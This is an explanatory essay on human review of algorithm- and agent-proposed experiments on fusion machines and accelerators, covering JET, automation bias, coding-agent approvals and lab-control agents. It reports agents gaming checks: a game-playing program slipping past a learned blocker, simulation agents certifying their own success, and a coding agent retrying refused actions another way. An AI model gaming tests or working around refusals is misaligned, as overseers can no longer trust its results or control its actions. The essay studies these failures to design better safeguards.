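The team first considered heat. Wear on JET's main coils depends on the square of the current multiplied by the time, and the absolute limit was 1.15 × 10¹¹ ampere-squared seconds. At the full magnetic field, which needs 76,000 amperes, the coils would reach this limit in about 20 seconds. The team chose a field of 1.9 tesla, just under half the maximum, which needs 36,000 amperes. The coils can carry that current for about 89 seconds.

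Other limits conflicted. To keep the current flowing for a minute, the plasma had to be hotter than about 29 million degrees, which required a low density. But the heating beams can pass straight through a thin plasma and damage the inner wall, so the team had to choose a beam voltage that suited the expected density. Three separate interlocks also guarded against beams passing through. Each beam injector could run for only 15 seconds, so the team planned to use four groups of injectors in turn.

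Another concern was the metal tiles at the bottom of the vessel, which take most of the exhaust heat. JET graded pulses by how much they fatigued the structure supporting the tiles. The structure would last for more than 33,333 pulses in the green band and fewer than 333 in the red band. The team first asked for permission to enter the orange band, just below red, and later the red band itself. JET had generally avoided this. The managers agreed because the machine had so little time left that fatigue damage no longer mattered much.

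Most of the work, however, was on software. JET's clock started each plasma at 40 seconds and had to end it by 80. Years earlier, someone had chosen the 80-second limit to restrict the amount of data, assuming nobody would need longer. The hardware did not require it. Many other systems contained copies of the number or had their own time limits. The team had to check 13 groups of systems, several of which protected the machine. The main instrument for measuring plasma density could not run long enough, so the team brought back an older one.

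The chief engineer approved the tests on a single form, with a checklist of the changes to each system. The checklist also covered reversing every change afterwards, so that the next ordinary pulse wouldn't run with altered protections. The team then held dry runs (pulses without plasma) during lunch breaks. At first these needed about 20 people and an hour of preparation. They exposed several faults but couldn't fully test the heating or the plasma control, which need a plasma.

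It took seven attempts with plasma to reach 60 seconds:

| Attempt | What stopped it | What the team did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The beam system would not accept settings for the full time | Adjusted its data acquisition speed |
| 2 and 3 | Coil protection reacted to the plasma current measurement | Found that a correction for sensor drift switched off after a fixed time, and changed it |
| 4 and 5 | A power supply in the beam system cut out | Adjusted its hardware settings |
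| 6 | A system that detects beams shining through the plasma | Bypassed a beam control program by using a mode last used in 2011 |
| 7 | Nothing | |

King and colleagues report no damage from any of the attempts. The people who approved the pulses missed a lot, but the protection systems were still active, so the mistakes led only to early stops. For example, after an alarm stopped the second attempt, the team looked for a cause, found none, and repeated the pulse in case the alarm was false. This was reasonable because they left the alarm on, and it stopped the third attempt too. Disabling it would have removed a protection before anyone knew whether the alarm was false.

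The team also used each result to support the next request. King, Lerche and colleagues explain in the slides for their conference talk, *Technical and Engineering Challenges for Long Pulses on JET-ILW*, that they used measurements from the first 30-second pulses to get permission to keep the plasma's exhaust on the tile that gave the best performance. SafeOpt enlarges its safe set in a similar way, but here the chief engineer and the program's leaders judged the evidence.

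JET's staff had a month to prepare and decades of experience. When a learning algorithm proposes 60 shots a day, people have much less time to review each one and catch the bad proposals.

### Blocking every dangerous action

An early experiment tested a much stricter kind of approval, in which a person could veto any action a learning program chose. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, used three Atari video games and defined certain outcomes as catastrophes. One researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four hours. Whenever the program was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe action and the program lost points. A neural network then learned to imitate these decisions and blocked actions in the researcher's place for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

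| Game | Catastrophe | Without blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | Over 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | Player shoots its own barriers | Over 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | Player loses a life on the first level | Over 10,000 (1 per 200 frames) | 1 per 10,000 frames |

A version of the program that lost points for catastrophes, but whose actions nobody blocked, never stopped causing them. In Pong, it avoided the forbidden area for a while, then gradually lost this learned behavior and entered the area again.

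Road Runner was harder because the player could die in many ways. The program could also raise its score by losing a life at the right moment, which let it replay the first level. An early version of the blocking network prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the program learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the coyote, a tactic the network didn't classify as dangerous. The death rate rose to 1 per 500 frames. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting their mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had labeled and retrained the network, which cut the rate by a factor of 20.

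The approver in this experiment made mistakes, and the program found a gap in what the network had learned from that approver. An optimizer for a fusion machine could exploit a reviewer's mistakes in the same way, without any intent. If settings in some region score well and the reviewer tends to overlook danger there, the optimizer will keep proposing them.

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time the method needs:

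time = time per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, the person had to watch for 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The time was this short only because the untrained program kept attempting the forbidden move. Later in training, it attempted the move about once in 100,000 frames. If it had attempted the move that rarely from the start, the person would have had to watch for about 110 days. For a more complex game, the researchers estimated at least a year. Training the overseer therefore takes more human time when the learner is safer.

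Reviewing fusion shots would take even more human time. Suppose a network needs 120 examples of dangerous proposals, and one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer would have to judge 120,000 proposals, which at five minutes each would take 10,000 hours. The reviewer could judge them offline without running any, but then nobody would find out whether the judgements were right. The games were also easier to supervise because the researchers chose only catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment, whereas a person can't react in time to stop a disruption that takes milliseconds.

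Human intervention has had the most success on hardware with robot arms, which are slow enough for people to step in. In a method called HIL-SERL, an operator watches the robot learn and steers it away from trouble, and the robot also learns from the corrections. However, somebody has to watch all the time. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the operator with simple rules based on one recorded demonstration. If the arm strays more than 2 centimeters from the demonstrated path, the program guides it back. If it gets stuck, the program returns it to a safe point and replays part of the recording.

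They tested the rules on six tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and hanging up a spoon. On five of them, the robot reached a 100% success rate at least as quickly as it did with a human operator. They measured training time and success, but not how much damage each method prevented. The rules depend on knowing a safe path from start to finish. The nearest equivalent on a fusion machine is a limit on how far each shot may differ from one that worked. Some accelerator groups already use such a limit.

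*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a second learning program that decides when to take over from the robot, what to do and when to hand back control. A person remains as a backup, but will have less to do as the program improves, and people are not good at watching for rare failures.

### When the machine's advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which the person follows wrong advice. Approving a bad proposal from an algorithm is usually an error of commission.

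The experiments closest to the work of a fusion control room used simulated industrial processes. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people to run one using a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced failures in which the system raised no alarm, while the others were only told that failures could happen. Those who had experienced missed alarms later made fewer errors of omission, but they were just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis. Operators may therefore learn that the absence of an alarm doesn't mean all is well, but still trust the machine's recommendations.

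In a second process-control experiment, *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, people first got used to an aid that was always right. The aid then either disappeared or gave a wrong answer. Accuracy fell in both cases, but it fell much further when the aid was wrong. Reviewers are in a similar position when an optimizer has proposed 50 good shots in a row and they must judge the 51st.

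Experience helps people catch wrong suggestions, but only partly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

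Pilots made a similar mistake in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024). They had to choose an airport to divert to, and one option, Hanover, was running out of capacity. Without AI support, one of eight pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic. When an AI system recommended it, six of eight did. With two other forms of AI support, four of eight and three of eight did. The groups were small, but a difference as large as that between one and six would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

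Some groups appear less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies with strong automation bias had used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the effect was much weaker or absent. A licensed JET session leader is more like these experts than like an online worker. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that cadets at the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public.

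But the radiologists were also experts at their own task, and the consequences of a mistake may explain some of the difference. Nobody in the mammogram study was treating a real patient, whereas a chief operating engineer who approves a bad shot has to deal with the damage. A radiologist can see the evidence in the image, though, while a reviewer in a control room is judging an event that hasn't happened yet, often with the algorithm's own prediction as the main evidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research showing that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to check, and an unfamiliar combination of 20 settings is extremely hard to check.

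None of these studies tested people who approve fusion shots. They are good evidence that a competent person can approve a bad recommendation, but the error rates in the studies don't apply to fusion approvals.

### Approving 97% of requests

The largest recent body of data on approval comes from programming. AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, often ask for permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its agent approve 97% of these requests. The company takes this as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them.

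The approval rate alone can't show how carefully users review requests. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97%. Measuring what people miss requires knowing which requests are dangerous. Anthropic therefore had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study that didn't reveal its purpose. At some point in each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

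An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that the classifier missed, so adding human review to the classifier would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic published these results to justify switching users from manual approval to its classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. C-2U's 60 shots a day are enough to reach the range where the testers did worst, but the control room crew had eight minutes between shots and was running a machine worth more than $100 million.

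Developers who do have something to lose admit to similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%, which is not significantly lower, so careful code review evidently doesn't guarantee careful approval of actions.

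The 65 survey respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than the others did, for six of the seven types of action. People who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents also reported approving more freely. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after they controlled for how much people used agents. The survey relies on self-reports, and the respondents were not a representative sample.

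A rough calculation shows what such rates would mean for a machine. Suppose one proposal in 100 would cause damage and the crew considers 60 in a day:

| Share of dangerous proposals the reviewer catches | Chance of at least one damaging shot |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| 13.6% | 41% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 90% | 6% |

A reviewer as inattentive as the paid testers would barely reduce the risk, but the laboratory could still truthfully say that a person had approved every shot.

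### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers most obviously need time, and preparing proposals in advance, as the C-2U team did, gives them more without slowing the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that studies disagree about whether rushing makes people more prone to automation bias. Extra time also won't help a reviewer who has no useful information to look at.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of trouble with coding agents and files. User review failed in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched off approval requests. In 31 the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. A list of coil currents has the same defect, because it doesn't show the forces and temperatures they would produce. A reviewer could judge a shot much better from a display with three parts: the settings that differ from the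 closest successful shot, the predicted forces and temperatures next to their limits, and any fixed time or range that the new settings would exceed. The third part would have helped at JET.

Some evidence suggests that showing reviewers what changed works. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the code before and after a change were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. These developers may just be more careful, but careful code review in general had no such association. Requests to approve a whole plan also seem to get more attention than requests to run a command. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of plans, though probably more often because they want something different than because the plan is dangerous.

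A reviewer also needs information the algorithm lacks, as the staff at TCV had about the strain on the coils. If both rely on the same model of the plasma, the model's mistakes will mislead the reviewer too. At JET, specialists in plasma control, power supplies and data systems explained the failed attempts. Stein, who studies safety reviews in the nuclear industry, warns that the process changes when reviewers routinely see an AI system's output before forming their own judgement. A simple remedy is for the physics operator to write down the expected result and any worries before seeing the algorithm's prediction.

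Approval can protect the hardware only if the reviewer can refuse a trial. On NSTX-U, an engineer responsible for protecting the machine decided whether to fire a shot, and the session leader couldn't overrule that decision. But in some preference-based methods, the expert must choose one of two candidates. When refusing, the reviewer also needs to give a reason the algorithm can use. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described refusing several requests from a coding agent, which then tried another way of doing the same thing. An optimizer that treats a refusal as a missing result could similarly propose a current only 1% lower. If the reviewer can forbid all currents above a certain value, the search has to stay below it.

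Feedback is the hardest thing to give reviewers, because most shots that a careless reviewer approves will be harmless, and carelessness looks like good judgement until something breaks. Laboratories could copy the method of the coding study and occasionally insert a dangerous proposal that the control system will not run. This would measure how many such proposals reviewers catch and give them practice. A reliable measurement takes many tests, since a reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 could still be missing up to 14% of dangerous proposals. The tests should also include confident recommendations that are wrong, because the experiment by Bahner and colleagues suggests that practice with missed alarms won't prepare people for these.

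### Are experts too cautious?

Some researchers also worry that experts approve too few trials, refusing good ones and keeping the search in familiar territory. Baltz and his colleagues saw the random steps on C-2U as a way around this habit. Psychologists study algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Approvers also have a personal reason for caution, because people will blame them for a broken coil but rarely for a missed discovery.

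Similar problems arise in robotics. Liu and colleagues switch off their automatic corrections once the robot needs few of them. They do this because the demonstration may not show the best way to do the task, and constant correction would keep the robot from finding a better one.

JET's 80-second pulse limit was set to save data storage, not to protect the machine. The number was in dozens of places, and it still blocked longer pulses that the machine could run after the limit was no longer needed. King and colleagues regret spending time on it that they could have used to improve the plasma. If engineers record the reason for each limit, their successors can tell which ones are safe to relax.

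Whether a refusal is too cautious depends on the trial's possible benefit and the loss if it damages the machine. If a damaging shot would stop the machine for 90 days, at 60 shots a day, the loss would be 5,400 shots. The reviewer should then refuse a trial worth no more than an ordinary shot if the risk of damage is above one in 5,400. Refusing such a trial over a one-in-1,000 risk would be right, though it may seem timid to the physicists. If the trial could reveal a way of running the machine that is worth 500 ordinary shots, a risk of up to about 9% would be justified.

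The calculation leaves out a lot, such as the possibility that the laboratory couldn't afford the repair. But it explains why JET's managers could reasonably let the tiles into the red band in the machine's last weeks, after avoiding it for years. If the tiles had been damaged so close to closure, they would have lost very few pulses. ITER's operators will have decades of experiments to lose, so they would have good reason to refuse a similar request in ITER's first years.

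## What changes when a language model proposes the experiment?

The optimizers described so far choose values for a short list of settings that people picked in advance. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can start from a request in ordinary words, work out which settings it involves and write a program to change them. Engineers call it an agent if it can also use software tools to carry out the steps. The people reviewing its proposal have to judge a whole procedure, possibly one that nobody has run before, rather than 20 numbers.

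### From a request to a moving magnet

The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, stores electrons in a ring to make X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations. Losing the beam usually interrupts everyone's work for at least half an hour. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that ran a multi-step experiment on this machine.

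The experiment involved insertion devices, the rows of magnets that make the electrons give off X-rays. Operators can widen or narrow the gap between the rows. The user asked for each device's largest and smallest gap over the past three days, and then for a scan from the largest to the smallest and back, measuring the height of the beam along the way. The scan would show whether the beam's size depends on the direction in which the gap changes. The assistant worked as follows:

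1. It condensed the request into a task description and selected the tools the task needed.
2. It wrote a complete plan, with the inputs and outputs of every step, before running any of them.
3. It looked up the control channels, the named values through which programs read and set the machine. The ALS has more than 230,000 channels, and the assistant searched a database of about 10,000 important ones to find what "ID gap" meant.
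4. It retrieved the past gaps from the archive and calculated the largest and smallest.
5. The language model wrote the scan program in three passes: an outline, a list of the results to return, and the code. Other software checks such code without running it.
6. The assistant needed an operator's approval, which the ALS requires for anything that writes to the control system.
7. The program ran, stopping at 30 gaps in each direction. At each one it waited five seconds and measured the beam five times.
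8. The software saved the code, results and plots so that others could check or repeat the work.

The measurements took about an hour and showed no significant effect of direction. Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, which Hellert and colleagues describe as a speedup of two orders of magnitude. If preparation time fell from five hours to three minutes, the whole job would fall from six hours to just over one. They present a single task and no failure rate, so we can't tell how often the assistant would pick a wrong channel or write a faulty scan.

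### What the operator approves

The assistant runs on Osprey, a software framework that can pause before any step with side effects and show the operator the plan or code to approve, edit or reject (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025, *Osprey*).

An operator who approves only the plan approves a scan "from maximum to minimum" before the software has looked up either value. The code is written later, and it can look correct even if the values are wrong. Suppose an insertion device never closes to a gap below 10 millimeters, but a faulty sensor once recorded a gap of 2. The program would correctly find the smallest value in the archive and try to close the device to 2 millimeters.

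Osprey can also enforce rules that don't depend on the operator noticing an error. Analysis programs run in read-only mode. A laboratory can list the channels that agents may change and set a minimum and maximum for each. A minimum of 10 millimeters would block the bad command in the example even if the operator had approved it. The approval requirement is easier to weaken, because users can change its settings with a short typed command while the system is running. A laboratory would therefore need to control who can change those settings on a machine that a bad command could damage.

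The Advanced Photon Source, a larger X-ray facility near Chicago, gives its agents less freedom. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, report that Osprey mostly reads data there. Where it can also send commands, software checks each one against a list of allowed channels and their limits. In one measurement of beam quality, the agent chooses the configuration and starts an existing scan routine instead of writing a new one. Staff can test an existing routine once instead of reviewing new code every time.

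Limits on individual channels still miss dangerous combinations, such as two heaters that are safe separately but not together. Du and colleagues therefore recommend that the control system also block such combinations. They advise treating an agent as a "fallible operator" and not relying on it to enforce safety limits.

Commands can also go unreviewed when one program relies on another to require approval. At the same facility, a program called BAIT MCP passes agents' commands to a queue that runs the instruments. The queue handles one operation at a time, so an agent can't move a device in the middle of a scan. But BAIT MCP has no approval step, because its developers left that to the program the operator uses to talk to the agent. Du and colleagues warn that if that program has no approval step either, the agent will move hardware without review.

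*Lightfall* (2026) describes control software that gives an agent access to new equipment as soon as staff install the equipment's software. Device controllers and separate safety systems refuse unsafe commands, whoever sends them, provided staff have set the limits correctly. Where a system instead uses a list of allowed channels, the agent cannot use new equipment until somebody adds it to the list.

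### Fifty hours at an X-ray beamline

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer hardware test at the National Synchrotron Light Source II in New York State. One scientist was in charge of a team of agents that worked for more than 50 hours over three sessions. One agent ran the instrument, another analyzed the X-ray patterns, and a third set up a Gaussian process, an established statistical method, to choose which points on the sample to measure. A lead agent coordinated the work. The language models therefore designed and adjusted the search but did not choose the individual measurement points.

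Setting up a basic automated experiment at this instrument used to take about six hours, and such experiments typically needed three experts. The scientist and the agents took about two hours. When the scientist asked for a change, such as a new objective, the modified search began measuring after a median of 22 minutes.

Luthra and colleagues then audited the messages to find out who had made each error and who had caught it. The lead agent introduced 45–61% of the errors, depending on the session. Between 32% and 41% of all corrections needed no repair to the code or settings, mostly because they concerned a wrong statement, such as a mistaken diagnosis.

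In one case, the lead agent confirmed that the minimum step between measurements was 0.01 millimeters, but the scientist then noticed on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05-millimeter grid. The setting was correct but had never taken effect. Similarly, the plasma on DIII-D sometimes received different heating from what the algorithm had requested. A reviewer therefore needs to see both what the agent requested and what the machine did.

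The agents also caught the scientist's mistakes, including a number that was wrong by a factor of ten. But the audit could include only errors that somebody noticed, and language models did most of the labeling. Human annotators confirmed 62–86% of the chains of events they checked. The test also provides little evidence about the risk of damage, since a badly chosen point on a sample usually just wastes a measurement.

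Luthra and colleagues report that language-model agents have also controlled a robotic chemistry laboratory and a robotic materials-research station. In fusion, *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) describes agents that set up, run and analyze simulations of compressed fuel. Its developers see the system as a first step toward AI control of power plants, but the work involved no real shots. It is unclear whether anyone has let a language model propose shots on a working fusion machine.

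### Can a language model tune an accelerator?

An early comparison found that language models were much worse at tuning than numerical optimizers. *Large Language Models for Human-Machine Collaborative Particle Accelerator Tuning through Natural Language* (Kaiser, Eichler and Lauscher, 2024) tested 14 models on a simulation of ARES, an accelerator in Hamburg. The models had to adjust five magnets to give the beam a chosen position and size on a screen. At each of up to 50 steps, the model received the earlier settings and results as text and replied with new settings.

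The table compares the numerical methods with GPT-4 Turbo, the model with the largest average improvement, under four sets of instructions.

| Method | Average change in beam error | Final beam error |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer trained by reinforcement learning | 99% lower | 0.02 mm |
| Bayesian optimization | 93% lower | 0.10 mm |
| Extremum seeking | 71% lower | 0.46 mm |
| GPT-4 Turbo, given an abstract math problem | 50% lower | 0.96 mm |
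| GPT-4 Turbo, told how the magnets work and asked to reason first | 23% lower | 1.34 mm |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told how the magnets work | 20% higher | 2.18 mm |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told only the tuning task | 45% higher | 2.65 mm |

GPT-4 Turbo did best when the instructions didn't mention an accelerator. Telling it what the magnets were for evidently didn't make up for its weakness at numerical search. The version without the accelerator also combined four beam measurements into one score, which may have made the problem easier. Each average comes from only nine runs, and results varied widely between them.

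Those models are several generations old. Hellert (2026), in *Autonomous discovery of accelerator commissioning algorithms*, tested newer ones on a different task, also in simulation. The models repeatedly rewrote the program that gets a beam circulating in a new storage ring, rather than choosing magnet settings directly. A published expert procedure needed an average of 207.5 particle injections. After 100 rounds of changes, the best programs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 needed 20.3 and 27.5.

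This is a large improvement, but the experts had designed their procedure for robustness across a longer series of corrections, not to use few injections. The models gained most of their advantage by removing cautious or redundant steps and taking fewer measurements. On a real machine, some of the removed steps might protect against faults that the simulator leaves out. Hellert also selected and scored the programs on the same 50 simulated machines, so the programs might do worse on others.

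In a harder version of the task, with faulty sensors and reversed magnet connections, the fastest program needed 679 injections but corrected only the timing and frequency of the accelerating field. The most thorough program needed 1,371, but it also corrected about two thirds of the reversed connections and identified most of the dead sensors. Operators might well prefer the slower program for a machine they are starting up for the first time.

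The agents also exploited mistakes in early versions of the test. Some actions that would take time on a real accelerator took none in the simulation, and the agents had access to some information that no control room would have. In one version, a program could certify its own success, so beams that had gone around the ring once counted as having survived 500 turns. Hellert fixed this by moving the scoring and the true machine errors out of the agents' reach. Limits on a real machine also need to be out of their reach, because an agent that can change the test for a safe shot may pass it without making the shot safer.

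Neither study shows whether a current language model would beat Bayesian optimization at choosing magnet settings. Laboratories may not need to know, since an agent can run a numerical optimizer, as one did in New York. Bayesian optimization is still the most widely used machine learning technique for tuning accelerators, according to the *Report on the Advanced Linear Collider Study Group (ALEGRO) Workshop 2026* (2026).

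### Knowledge that nobody made into a constraint

An agent can search manuals and logbooks for dangers that nobody has included in an optimizer's constraints. The learned controller's developers didn't know about the coil strain on TCV. If a manual had warned about it, an agent might have found the warning before the first shot, but it could not have found a warning that existed only in the staff's memories.

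Agents can also look for faults without being allowed to change anything. At the Advanced Photon Source, an agent searched two years of archived data to count how often each beam position monitor had failed, and identified the worst ones for repair. A similar search might have revealed the deteriorating coil on NSTX-U.

But an agent may find a warning and still not follow it. Du and colleagues point out that a model may misinterpret or misapply written instructions. Hellert's experiments also suggest that working code is more useful to an agent than explanations. When the models started from a program that couldn't capture a beam, a library of tested routines cut the number of injections to between the tens and the low hundreds. With only six short physics documents, the number usually stayed in the hundreds. If an agent finds a real danger in a manual, staff should therefore turn it into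 a limit that software enforces.

Language also allows new kinds of mistakes. An agent may misread a request and change the wrong magnet by an amount within that magnet's limits. It may then give a convincing but false reason for the change, which is particularly dangerous because people tend to accept a machine's wrong advice. Several agents may repeat the same reason, but Du and colleagues warn that their agreement is not independent confirmation if they all got the reason from one logbook entry.

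People can't read everything agents produce, either. In the New York experiments, the scientist wrote less than 1% of the text the team exchanged and made about a third of the decisions. After the scientist decided on a change, the agents usually began editing the code within three or four minutes. Luthra and colleagues suggest accepting low-risk decisions automatically and keeping human approval for safety-critical actions and matters of judgement. This would give reviewers more time for the important decisions, but somebody has to define "low-risk" correctly.

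### Official advice

Government advice on these systems is recent. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from six other countries, and published it on December 3, 2025. Operational technology means the computer systems that run physical equipment. The guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as essential public services, rather than research laboratories.

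CISA and its partners warn that a model of an industrial process can drift over time and that AI can lead to safety procedures being bypassed. Research machines face both risks, because their hardware also drifts and an agent may be able to act without approval.

Du and colleagues advise research facilities more specifically to have a person confirm consequential or irreversible actions and to let an operator override the agent at any moment. Limits on movement, speed and exposure should be built into the equipment's controllers or the control system wherever possible, so that they hold whatever the agent does. Each approval should cover one change under stated conditions, and the software should check those conditions again just before it acts. An agent could then not use last week's approval to run a similar scan on a machine that has since drifted.
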